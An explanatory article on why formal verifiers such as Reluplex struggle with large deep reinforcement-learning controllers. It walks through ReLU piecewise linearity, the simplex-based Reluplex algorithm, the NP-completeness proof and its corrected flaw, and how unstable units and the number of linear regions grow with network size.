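# Why formal verifiers such as Reluplex struggle with the size of deep reinforcement-learning controllers

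## What a verifier is asked to prove about a neural controller

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a given range. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property, such as that an output never exceeds a limit, and tries to prove the property or find an input that violates it. Such proofs matter most for networks that control machines, where one wrong output on a rare input can cause an accident. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier of that name and applied it to a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had verified. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that a network they had trained to drive a simulated car was still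 too large for such tools.

### A controller that drives a car

The simulator was TORCS, an open-source racing game that researchers use as a test bed. *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013) gives the ranges of its sensors and pedals. Track position is 0 on the centre line, −1 at the right edge and +1 at the left edge, and values outside that range mean the car has left the track. The gas pedal runs from 0 to 1. The game updates every 20 milliseconds of simulated time. Verma and colleagues' network took 29 sensor readings, including track position, and output two numbers, acceleration and steering.

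From here on, the example is the rule that such a controller must not accelerate hard when the car is at the edge of the track. "At the edge" means a track position between 0.9 and 1, which covers only the left edge for now, and "hard" means a pedal value of 0.8 or more. These thresholds are illustrative.

The driving network was trained with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy. Driving needs continuous actions, since the pedal can take any value in its range. This rules out some well-known methods, such as DQN, the algorithm that learned to play Atari games. DQN has one output unit per possible action, as *Reward Machines* (2020) explains, and a continuous range contains infinitely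 many actions. Dividing the range into steps helps little, because a robot arm with seven joints and just three settings per joint has 3⁷ = 2,187 actions, and finer control requires even more.

*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains two networks. The actor takes an observation and outputs an action. The critic takes an observation and an action and estimates the future reward. During training, the algorithm fits the critic to stored experience and adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate. It also keeps a slowly changing copy of each network to stabilise learning. After training, the critic, both copies and the random noise added to actions for exploration can be discarded. A verifier needs to examine only the actor, which is now a fixed function from the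 car's sensor readings to its pedal and steering commands.

### ReLU networks and their straight pieces

The actor is a feedforward network, in which values pass through layers of units from input to output without loops. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function. In a ReLU network, the hidden units, those between input and output, use the rectified linear unit, which outputs max(0, x). A ReLU unit is active when its sum is positive and it passes that sum on, and inactive when it outputs 0. The values in a hidden layer are ReLU(WV + B), where V is the values in the previous layer, W is the weights between the two layers and B is the hidden layer's biases. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers.

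Lillicrap and colleagues used ReLU units in every hidden layer of their actors and tanh at the output, to keep actions between −1 and 1. A verifier can work around the tanh because it always increases, so a limit on its output corresponds to a limit on its input. If the designer rescales the output to the pedal's range of 0 to 1, the verifier can replace the condition "pedal at 0.8 or more" with "value before tanh at about 0.69 or more".

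The rest of the network is piecewise linear. If every ReLU unit is fixed as active or inactive, each outputs either its weighted sum or zero. A weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula plus a constant. That formula holds for all inputs that produce the same pattern of active and inactive units. Where a unit switches, a different formula applies, and the two agree at the boundary.

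A toy controller with three ReLU units shows the effect. Let p be the track position and let the pedal value be

a(p) = 1000 × [ReLU(p − 0.953) − 2 ReLU(p − 0.954) + ReLU(p − 0.955)].

Up to p = 0.953, all three units are inactive and the pedal stays at 0. Above that, the first unit is active and the pedal value rises to 1 at 0.954. The second unit then becomes active and brings the value back to 0 at 0.955, where the third becomes active and keeps it at 0. The graph has four straight pieces, and the car accelerates hard only while p is between 0.9538 and 0.9542.

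### Queries and their answers

A query asks a verifier whether any input in a given region produces an output that meets a given condition. The condition is usually the negation of what the designer wants. To prove that the pedal stays below 0.8 at the edge of the track, one asks whether any input at the edge puts it at 0.8 or more. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) represents a query as a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The network violates the property exactly when f(x) is in Y for some x in X. Reluplex takes both sets as lists of linear constraints that must all hold. The format of the field's annual competition also permits "or", so one query can cover both the left and right edges of the track.

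For the real actor, the region needs a range for each of the 29 readings. Track position gets 0.9 to 1, and the other 28 get whatever range the designer expects on the road. But a box of independent ranges also contains combinations that no car could produce. For example, TORCS has range finders that measure the distance to the edge of the track, and a car at the left edge cannot have 200 metres of track to its left. Extra linear constraints between the readings can exclude some of these impossible combinations.

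A verifier can give three kinds of answer:

- **SAT**, short for satisfiable: an input of the kind described exists. The verifier returns it as a counterexample, and the property is false.
- **UNSAT**: no such input exists anywhere in the region, so the property holds.
- **Timeout**: the allotted time ran out first, and the property remains open.

Katz and colleagues got all three outcomes on the aircraft networks, which advise a drone whether to turn away from an intruder. They proved for 42 networks that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. On another property, Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Reluplex timed out on a third property, which was that one particular network never advises a strong turn when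 the vertical separation is large. A SAT answer can also show that the property was badly chosen. For 35 networks, Reluplex found cases in which "clear of conflict" scored as the worst advice although the intruder was distant and slow. This later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice.

A SAT answer is easier for an outsider to check than an UNSAT one. Anyone can run the network on a counterexample and look at the output, whereas an UNSAT answer covers infinitely many inputs and depends on the verifier's reasoning. The competition's rules reflect this difference. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) explains that when two tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the one that reports a violation, and the organisers run its counterexample through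 the network themselves. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer brings a 150-point penalty.

Testing, by contrast, checks only samples. A tester who runs the toy controller at 0.90, 0.91 and so on up to 1.00 sees a pedal value of 0 eleven times and may conclude that the controller is safe. Random sampling does better here, since the bad band fills 0.4 per cent of the region and a thousand random tries would almost certainly hit it. But random sampling can fail when there are many inputs. If a fault appears only when five separate readings each fall within a band that narrow, about one random sample in a trillion will find it. Certification work on collision avoidance had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered even that too few to prove that a network with continuous inputs has no faults.

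A proof can use the straight pieces instead. On each piece of the toy controller, the pedal value is highest at one end, so evaluating the five endpoints 0.9, 0.953, 0.954, 0.955 and 1 is enough. The endpoint 0.954 gives full throttle, so the answer is SAT.

### Sound, complete, and SMT

A verifier is sound if whatever it proves is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Sampling tools are unsound when they do more than report counterexamples. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2025 competition, searches for violations with well-spread sample points and a local search around the extremes. When it finds none, it may report "unsat", a verdict its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound.

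A method can also be sound and incomplete. Suppose it bounds each unit of the toy controller separately over the region from 0.9 to 1. The first unit lies between 0 and 0.047, the third between 0 and 0.045, and the second can be as low as 0, so the pedal value cannot exceed 1000 × (0.047 + 0.045) = 92. This bound is correct but far above the real maximum of 1. The method therefore has to return "unknown" when asked whether the value can reach 2, although the correct answer is no. More time does not help unless the method can tighten its bounds.

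Reluplex is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. Such solvers decide logical formulas over a mathematical theory, such as linear arithmetic, by combining a search through cases with a specialised solver for that theory. A ReLU network can be written as one of these formulas. The weighted sums become linear equations, the limits on inputs and outputs become linear inequalities, and each ReLU unit adds a choice between two cases. Either its sum is at least 0 and its output equals the sum, or its sum is at most 0 and its output is 0. General-purpose SMT solvers can accept this formula unchanged, while Reluplex adds the ReLU function to the theory itself.

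Katz and colleagues proved their method sound and complete, but the program they ran can make rounding errors. It uses floating-point numbers instead of exact fractions, which are at least ten times slower. They monitored the accumulated rounding error and reset the calculation when the error grew too large, but conceded that this does not guarantee soundness.

### One decision, or a whole drive

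So far the rule about the edge of the track has been a single-decision property. It concerns one pass through the network, from one set of readings to one pedal value, with no model of the car or the road. Marzari and colleagues call checking such a property step-wise verification. In their example, a robot with an obstacle straight ahead must never choose "forward", however its sensor readings vary within a small margin of noise.

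A closed-loop property concerns the controller and its environment together over many steps. The actor's output moves the car, which changes the readings that go back into the actor. The closed-loop version of the rule starts from a set of initial states, say every state with the car near the centre line at moderate speed, and requires that the car is never at the edge with the pedal at 0.8 or more at any of the next 500 steps (ten seconds of driving). Tool developers also use the terms open-loop and closed-loop verification. In the competition report, the team behind the tool CORA illustrates closed-loop verification with a network that must keep a car at a safe distance over some time horizon.

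If the single-decision query returns UNSAT for every combination of readings that the car can meet at either edge, the closed-loop rule follows without modeling the car's physics, because the car will not accelerate hard at either edge whatever path it takes. A SAT answer is less conclusive, because the counterexample may be a set of readings that the car never encounters on any drive from the permitted starts. In that case, the single-decision property fails but the closed-loop rule still holds.

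The rule is presumably meant to keep the car on the track. Staying on the track is also a closed-loop property, and no proof about the pedal alone can establish it, because a fast car can slide off with the pedal at 0. Marzari and colleagues similarly point out that errors can compound, so a policy can be robust at every step and still end up somewhere unsafe after a long run. To prove that the car stays on the track, a verifier would need a model of how the car moves. In TORCS, that model covers traction, aerodynamics and fuel consumption. In the competition version, it also covers the server repeating the last command when the driving program takes longer than 10 milliseconds to reply.

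Verma and colleagues' objection concerns the network itself, so it applies even before the query includes any physics. For the toy controller, which has one input and three ReLU units, checking five endpoints was enough to settle the query. A DDPG actor for the same game has 29 inputs and far more units, but each unit still only computes max(0, x), so the complexity of individual units doesn't explain why the larger network is harder to verify.

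## How Reluplex decides a query

The number of choices grows with the network because each ReLU unit adds an "or" to the formula. Without these choices, a query would be just a list of linear constraints, which fast algorithms have been able to solve for decades. Reluplex postpones the choices as long as it can and often reaches an answer without making most of them.

### The naive encoding

The obvious approach is to let a general-purpose SMT solver make the choices. Its SAT engine picks a case for each unit, and its linear-arithmetic solver checks whether the resulting constraints have a common solution. If they have none, the SAT engine picks another combination. With n ReLU units there are 2ⁿ combinations, so the solver may have to solve 2ⁿ linear problems.

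The toy controller has three units and therefore eight combinations. If only the first unit is active, p must lie between 0.953 and 0.954, and the pedal value is 1000 × (p − 0.953). This reaches 0.8 at p = 0.9538, so the linear problem has a solution and the query is SAT. If only the second unit is active, p must be at least 0.954 and at most 0.953, which is impossible. Three more combinations also place contradictory bounds on p, but a solver that simply works through the list still has to check them.

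The search can stop at the first combination that has a solution. But to prove that something bad cannot happen, the solver has to refute every combination, as *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017) explains. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the exponential number of calls to the linear solver as one reason this approach fails on large networks. The problem also occurs in practice. Katz and colleagues gave four general-purpose SMT solvers four hours for each of eight simple satisfiable queries about the aircraft networks, and no solver answered more than two.

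Mixed-integer programming, which allows some variables to take only whole-number values, runs into the same difficulty. For a unit with sum x and output y, Katz and colleagues introduced two variables, on and off, each of which is 0 or 1 and which add up to 1. With M as a very large constant, they required y ≥ 0 and

−M × off ≤ x − y ≤ M × off,  y ≤ M × on,  x ≤ M × on.

When *off* is 0, the first constraint forces *y* to equal *x*, as in an active unit. When *on* is 0, the last two force *y* to 0 and *x* to at most 0, as in an inactive unit. The formula no longer contains an "or", but the solver still has to find the right value of *on* for each unit. The team tried this encoding with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. It quickly solved the three queries that it could solve without splitting into cases, and timed out on the other five.

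### Simplex as a test for solutions

Reluplex extends simplex, the standard algorithm for linear programming. People mostly use simplex to find the largest or smallest value of a linear formula under linear constraints. A verifier needs only the algorithm's first phase, which either finds a solution to the constraints or shows that none exists.

Every variable has a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound, and either bound may be infinite. The equations that link the variables form the tableau. Each row has one variable on the left and a weighted sum of other variables on the right. The variables on the left are called basic, and all the others are called non-basic.

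Simplex turns a constraint into a row by introducing a new basic variable. For example, 2x + 3y ≤ 6 becomes the row s = 2x + 3y, with an upper bound of 6 on s. For an equation, the new variable has the same lower and upper bound. Biases also become bounds in this way. For example, the first unit of the toy controller has the sum z = p − 0.953, which becomes the row s = p − z with both bounds of s at 0.953.

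Every variable starts at 0, which satisfies all the rows but may leave some values outside their bounds. Simplex then corrects those values with two operations, both of which keep the rows true. An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it. If the non-basic variable rises by δ and has the coefficient c in a row, that row's basic variable rises by cδ. A pivot swaps a basic variable with a non-basic one by solving the basic variable's row for the non-basic variable and substituting the result into the other rows. This rewrites the equations without changing any variable's value.

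A basic variable can't be updated directly, because its row determines its value. If it is out of bounds, simplex searches its row for a non-basic variable that has room to move in the right direction, pivots the two, and then updates the variable that was out of bounds. This may push another variable out of bounds, and simplex then repairs that one.

If no variable in the row can move in the needed direction without leaving its bounds, the problem has no solution. Suppose s = x + y, x and y lie between 0 and 1, and s must be at least 3. When x and y are both 1, s is 2 and cannot go higher, so this row alone proves UNSAT. If every variable is within its bounds, the current values are a solution. A careless choice of pivots can make simplex repeat the same sequence forever, but selection rules such as Bland's rule prevent this.

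### What Reluplex adds

Simplex cannot express the ReLU relation, y = max(0, x), as a row of its tableau. Katz and colleagues therefore made it a new kind of constraint, so that a network and a query become a single list of constraints with no "or" in it. Each ReLU unit has a backward variable b, which is the weighted sum from the previous layer, and a forward variable f, which is the output passed to the next layer. Rows of the tableau connect b to the layer before and f to the layer after, but only the ReLU relation, f = max(0, b), connects b to f.

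The ReLU relation is not a row of the simplex tableau, so Reluplex can leave it violated temporarily, just as simplex lets variables go out of bounds. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes the method's principle as always keeping a value for every variable, even when some constraints do not hold. Reluplex first uses simplex to repair the bounds, and it repairs violated ReLU relations only when every variable is within its bounds. It keeps simplex's operations and adds five rules.

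| Rule | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Update_b | f ≠ max(0, b), f is at least 0 and b is non-basic | Sets b to the value of f |
| Update_f | f ≠ max(0, b) and f is non-basic | Sets f to max(0, b) |
| PivotForRelu | b or f is basic | Swaps it with a non-basic variable, so that an update can change it |
| ReluSplit | The bounds of b allow both negative and positive values | Creates two cases, b ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0 |
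| ReluSuccess | All bounds and all ReLU relations hold | Returns SAT |

After a split, the unit is linear in both cases.

### A run without a split

Katz and colleagues illustrate the rules with a network that has one input x, two hidden ReLU units and one output y. The first unit receives x, the second receives −x, and y is the sum of their outputs. The query asks whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. Katz and colleagues say that this network always returns its input unchanged, but its equations give y = |x|. The two functions are equal for inputs between 0 and 1, so the error does not affect the example.

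With b₁ and f₁ for the first unit and b₂ and f₂ for the second, the initial tableau is

a₁ = −x + b₁
a₂ = x + b₂
a₃ = −f₁ − f₂ + y.

The new variables a₁, a₂ and a₃ are basic. Each has lower and upper bounds of 0, so the rows force b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. The forward variables f₁ and f₂ must be at least 0, and the backward variables b₁ and b₂ have no bounds yet.

All values start at 0, which is too low for y. Since y is non-basic, an update raises it to 0.5, but this also raises a₃ to 0.5, above its upper bound of 0. Simplex pivots a₃ with f₁, which turns the third row into

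f₁ = −f₂ + y − a₃.

It then sets a₃ back to 0, which raises f₁ to 0.5. Every variable is now within its bounds, but the first unit has a sum of 0 and an output of 0.5, and a ReLU unit with a sum of 0 must output 0.

Update_b repairs this by raising b₁ to 0.5. Both ReLU relations now hold, but a₁ has risen to 0.5. Simplex pivots a₁ with x, so the first two rows become

x = b₁ − a₁
a₂ = b₁ + b₂ − a₁.

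Resetting a₁ to 0 raises both x and a₂ to 0.5. Another pivot swaps a₂ with b₂ and gives the row b₂ = −b₁ + a₁ + a₂. Setting a₂ to 0 then lowers b₂ to −0.5. The second unit's output is already 0, as it should be for a negative sum, so no constraint is left to repair.

| After this step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y too low |
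| Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ too high |
| Pivot a₃ with f₁, reset a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | first ReLU relation |
| Update_b on the first unit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | a₁ too high |
| Pivot a₁ with x, reset a₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | a₂ too high |
| Pivot a₂ with b₂, reset a₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

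ReluSuccess now applies, and Reluplex returns SAT with the input 0.5. The naive encoding has four combinations of active and inactive units for this network, but Reluplex found a solution without choosing a case for either unit.

### When repairs are not enough

The run depended on a lucky choice of pivot. When a₃ was too high, simplex could equally have pivoted it with f₂. Then f₂ rises to 0.5 while b₂ is still 0, so Update_b raises b₂ to 0.5. This pushes a₂ = x + b₂ above its bound. Simplex can't lower x, which is already at its lower bound of 0, so it has to lower b₂ back to 0, and the second unit's relation fails again. Both b₂ and f₂ are now basic, so neither can change until PivotForRelu swaps one out.

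Since repairs can undo each other in this way, Reluplex limits how many it tries before splitting. The implementation counts how often it has applied Update_b, Update_f or PivotForRelu to each unit and splits on the unit when the count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. The aim is to split only on units that keep needing repair. On the query about an intruder approaching from directly ahead, the deepest nesting of splits averaged 22, although each aircraft network has 300 units.

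Reluplex cannot decide some queries without a split. Suppose the input x of the two-unit network can be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the query is whether the output can be between 1.5 and 2. It cannot, because the output is |x|, which is at most 1. But without the ReLU relations, the linear constraints have solutions, such as x = 0, f₁ = 1.5 and f₂ = 0. So without a split, Simplex will never report a failure and the repairs will never succeed.

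*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) classes Reluplex as a special case of branch and bound, a family of methods that split a problem into cases and discard those that a simpler calculation can settle. For each case, Reluplex solves the linear problem without the ReLU relations. If that problem has no solution, neither does the full case, and Reluplex can discard it. Otherwise, Reluplex still has to make the relations hold, through repairs or further splits.

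### Settling units through their bounds

Reluplex can often work out that a unit is active or inactive without splitting on it. Any row of the tableau gives bounds on its basic variable. For a row

v = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + …,

the lowest possible value of v comes from taking the lower bound of each w with a positive coefficient and the upper bound of each w with a negative one. The highest possible value comes from the opposite choices. If either result is tighter than the bound that v already has, Reluplex adopts it, and the new bound may tighten others in turn. If the sum of a ReLU unit cannot be negative, the unit is active throughout the region, and if the sum cannot be positive, the unit is inactive.

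In the worked example, solving the second row for b₂ gives b₂ = a₂ − x. Since a₂ is 0 and x lies between 0 and 1, b₂ lies between −1 and 0, so the second unit is inactive. Similarly, b₁ lies between 0 and 1, so the first unit is active. These bounds determine the state of both units before any search and rule out the unlucky pivot through f₂.

For the query with inputs from −1 to 1, the bounds alone do not determine whether either unit is active, but splitting on the first unit determines both. If b₁ ≥ 0, the input is at least 0, so b₂ = −x is at most 0 and the second unit is inactive. The output then equals b₁. If b₁ ≤ 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second is active, so the output equals −x. In both cases the output is at most 1, which contradicts the requirement that it be at least 1.5. Reluplex therefore returns UNSAT after one split, having refuted two cases instead of the four combinations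 in the naive encoding.

On the aircraft networks, too, Katz and colleagues often saw that once Reluplex had split on about 10 per cent of the units, the tighter bounds settled all the others. Ordinary simplex programs calculate new bounds sparingly because the calculation takes time. Calculating them is more useful in Reluplex, because each unit they settle halves the number of combinations left. The implementation tightens the bounds of one variable after every pivot and goes through the whole tableau every few thousand pivots.

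Reluplex can also save time when a unit's sum can fall only very slightly below 0. It raises the sum's lower bound to 0 and treats the unit as active, which excludes a small range of possible solutions. Any solution it finds in the remaining space is real, so it can answer SAT. If it finds none, it must still search the excluded range before it can answer UNSAT.

### Going back more than one split

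Tightening can also raise a variable's lower bound above its upper bound, which shows that the case is impossible. If the solver has made no splits, it returns UNSAT. Otherwise, it has to undo at least the latest split and try another case.

The solver can often undo more than its most recent split. In an example from Katz and colleagues, it has made eight nested splits when it finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth. Changing splits six, seven and eight cannot remove the contradiction, so the solver can undo all three at once and try the other case of the fifth split. It thus avoids searching the untried cases of the three later splits, each of which could have led to many more splits. This technique, called conflict analysis, is standard in SAT and SMT solvers.

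### Rounding errors

An UNSAT answer depends on every step of a calculation that may be very long. Katz and colleagues prove that, in exact arithmetic, no step loses a solution. Pivots only rewrite the equations, and updates only change the current values. Tightened bounds exclude only values that the equations already make impossible. At a split, the unit's sum in any solution is either at least 0 or at most 0, so one of the two cases contains that solution. If every case ends in a contradiction, the query has no solution.

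The program loses this guarantee because it uses floating-point numbers. A query about a large network can take millions of pivots, and exact fractions with very large numerators or denominators would slow each one down. But a rounding error could make a bound slightly too tight, or make a variable seem unable to move when it can still move a little. Reluplex could then discard a case that contains a counterexample and report that an unsafe network is safe.

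Reluplex checks for accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots. It puts the current values of the non-basic variables into the original equations, calculates what the basic variables should be, and adds up the differences from their stored values. If the total exceeds 10⁻⁶, it rebuilds the current tableau from the original one. The rebuild takes far fewer pivots than the search has made, so less error builds up. Most of the experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer.

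A rebuild corrects the equations from that point on, but it cannot bring back a case the solver has already discarded. Katz and colleagues suggested that later work could strengthen the guarantee by repeating the floating-point solution in exact arithmetic or by having the solver write out a proof that a separate program can check.

### Why the search always ends

The proof that Reluplex is complete uses the naive approach of splitting on every unit at the outset. With n units, this gives at most 2ⁿ cases, and every unit is linear in each case. Simplex can decide each case in a finite number of steps, so the solver eventually either finds a solution or shows that no case has one.

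The lazier strategy also terminates. Each round of bound repairs is finite if simplex follows a rule such as Bland's, a unit can go through only a fixed number of ReLU repairs before the solver splits on it, and the network has only n units. But this argument still allows up to n splits along a path. In the worst case, Reluplex splits on every unit and must solve as many linear problems as the naive encoding requires. A worst case like this is expected because the problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm is fast on every instance of such a problem.

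## Why the work grows with the number of ReLU units

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, because each of them can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore provide one for all of them. To show that verification is NP-complete, Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logic formulas, into queries about ReLU networks.

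### A logic formula written as a network

A 3-SAT formula has variables that are either true or false. It joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give an example with four variables and three clauses:

(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄).

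The problem is to decide whether any assignment of true and false makes the whole formula true.

The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A negated variable enters a clause as 1 − x. Each clause then gets the score

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (sum of its three literals)).

If all three literals are false, the sum and the score are both 0. If at least one is true, the sum is 1 or more, the ReLU unit outputs 0 and the score is 1. The ReLU unit caps the score at 1. Without it, a clause with three true literals would score 3 and could make up for two false clauses. The network's output is the sum of the scores, and the query is whether it can equal the number of clauses.

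In the example, setting X₁, X₂ and X₄ to 1 and X₃ to 0 gives the clauses literal sums of 2, 2 and 1. Every clause scores 1, so the output is 3 and the query is SAT. Changing X₄ to 0 lowers the last sum to 0 and the output to 2.

The difficulty is that a query can restrict an input to a range but not to the two values 0 and 1. If every input is ½, every literal is also ½, every clause has a sum of 1.5, and the output reaches its target whatever the formula says. Katz and colleagues therefore added a second gadget for each variable. It computes

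max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε, and the query requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 pass this test.

### What was wrong with the proof

In fact every input between 0 and 1 passes. With ε = 0.1, the gadget outputs 0.1 at x = 0 and x = 1, and 0 at x = ½, all within the permitted range. The input with every variable at ½ therefore still satisfies the query, and the translation answers SAT even for formulas that no assignment makes true. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed this out and replaced the gadget with

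max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which the query requires to be exactly 0. The first two terms add up to the distance between x and ½, so the result is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. In the journal version of the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues made a different repair. They kept their gadget but required its output to be at least ε/2, which leaves only inputs within ε/2 of 0 or 1.

The other half of the proof, that verification is in NP, also had a gap. Katz and colleagues used the satisfying input as the certificate. But inputs are real numbers, and the proof put no limit on how many digits one might need, so it did not show that the certificate could be checked in polynomial time.

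Sälzer and Lange accepted the theorem but doubted the argument for it, so they used the pattern of active and inactive units as the certificate instead. The pattern takes one bit per unit, and once it is fixed, the query is a linear program, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length, so the original certificate also works.

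### How small a hard network can be

The translation needs few ReLU units. Each variable's gadget uses two and each clause uses one, while negations and sums use none. A formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses therefore needs 2 × 100 + 430 = 630 units.

These units fit in a single hidden layer. In Sälzer and Lange's version, each variable adds the distance between x and ½, which is at most ½, to the output, and each clause subtracts max(0, 1 − sum), which is 0 only if the clause is satisfied. For 100 variables, the query is whether the output can be exactly 50. The output reaches 50 only if every variable is 0 or 1 and no clause subtracts anything. The problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even when all weights and biases come from just three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

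Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in the worst case. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

None of this shows that trained networks are hard to verify. The theorem rules out an algorithm that is fast on all networks and queries, unless every NP problem has a fast algorithm. The proof uses networks built to encode logic formulas, and there is no particular reason to expect that training a network to drive a car would produce such an encoding. There is also no threshold at 630 units. NP-completeness describes how solving time grows with problem size, and a particular network with 630 units, or with 6,000, may be easy to verify.

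### Unstable units

For a trained network, verification time depends largely on how many ReLU units are unstable, meaning that the bounds the verifier computes in advance for the unit's sum allow both negative and positive values. Reluplex's splitting rule applies only to these units. All other units are linear throughout the input region, so a network with k unstable units gives the verifier at most 2ᵏ cases to consider, however many units it has in total. If a network has 1,800 units and none are unstable, a query about it is a single linear problem, but with 40 unstable units the number of cases can reach about 1.1 trillion.

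A larger input region can make more units unstable. If each input can vary by r on either side of a central value, the sum of a unit in the first layer can vary either way by r times the total of its absolute weights. The unit is unstable if its sum at the centre is closer to zero than that. For example, a unit with 29 inputs and weights of 0.1 or −0.1 has absolute weights that total 2.9. Its sum can vary by 0.029 either way if each input can vary by 0.01, and by 0.29 if each input can vary by 0.1. If its sum at the centre is 0.2, the unit is stable in the smaller region and unstable in the larger one.

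In later layers, a verifier can count a unit as unstable even though its state never changes. The network from the Reluplex example has an input x and two units with outputs f₁ = max(0, x) and f₂ = max(0, −x). For x between −1 and 1, each output lies between 0 and 1. If we add a second layer with a unit whose sum is f₁ + f₂ − 1.5, a verifier that treats f₁ and f₂ as independent puts this sum between −1.5 and 0.5 and counts the unit as unstable. But f₁ and f₂ are never both positive, so f₁ + f₂ is at most 1, which means the new unit's sum is at most −0.5 and the unit is always inactive.

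These errors accumulate with depth because each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's. If the absolute values of the weights into each unit sum to 3 and the ReLU units do not clip the bounds, the width of the bounds triples at each layer, reaching 27 times the original width after three layers and 729 times after six. Splitting has the opposite effect, because fixing one early unit as active or inactive narrows the bounds in every later layer.

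Widening a layer tends to add unstable units in two ways. First, a layer of 600 units has twelve times as many units as a layer of 50, so if the same fraction is unstable, it has twelve times as many unstable units. Second, each sum in the next layer has twelve times as many uncertain terms, which widens the bounds on that sum. Wider layers usually have smaller weights, which offsets part of this widening. But if the weights shrink with the square root of the width, as in common initialization schemes, the total of the absolute weights still grows by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. The sums themselves hardly grow, because positive and negative terms mostly cancel out, so the wider bounds are more likely to include zero. Training changes the weights, however, and a particular wide network can have fewer unstable units than a narrow one.

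Katz and colleagues tried to prove that any two nearby inputs, anywhere in the input space, give similar outputs. The query has to include two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLU units, and it cannot be limited to a small region. They proved this property only for small networks.

### Inputs and regions

The 2ᵏ cases include many that no input can produce. In the toy controller, only four of the eight combinations ever occur, because three switching points cut a line into four pieces. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer switches along a straight line, and three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions. With d inputs, each unit switches on a hyperplane, the equivalent of a line or plane in d dimensions. Ferlez and Shoukry, in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, use a standard result from geometry, that n hyperplanes cut the space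 into at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

regions, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i units from n. For three units this gives 4 regions with one input, 7 with two and 8 with three, and the last equals 2³. Further inputs add nothing, since every combination already occurs.

| Units in the layer | Inputs | Maximum number of regions | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 2.4 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
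| 50 | 29 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 600 | 5 | 6.4 × 10¹¹ | 4.1 × 10¹⁸⁰ |
| 600 | 29 | 2.2 × 10⁴⁹ | 4.1 × 10¹⁸⁰ |

The top row describes one 50-unit layer of an aircraft network, which has five inputs and 300 units in six layers. The bottom row describes a 600-unit layer that receives the car's 29 sensor readings. Both maximums are far below 2ⁿ, but the car's is about 10⁴³ times the aircraft's. Adding units raises the maximum more when there are more inputs. Going from 50 to 600 units multiplies it by about 270,000 with five inputs and by about 2 × 10³⁴ with 29.

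These are upper limits for the whole input space. A query usually covers only part of it, and a verifier can often discard many regions at once.

In a deeper network, the second layer can divide every region of the first, so the layers' limits on the number of regions multiply. A network with five inputs and six layers of 50 units can have up to about 2 × 10³⁸ regions, and one with 29 inputs and three layers of 600 units can have up to about 10¹⁴⁸.

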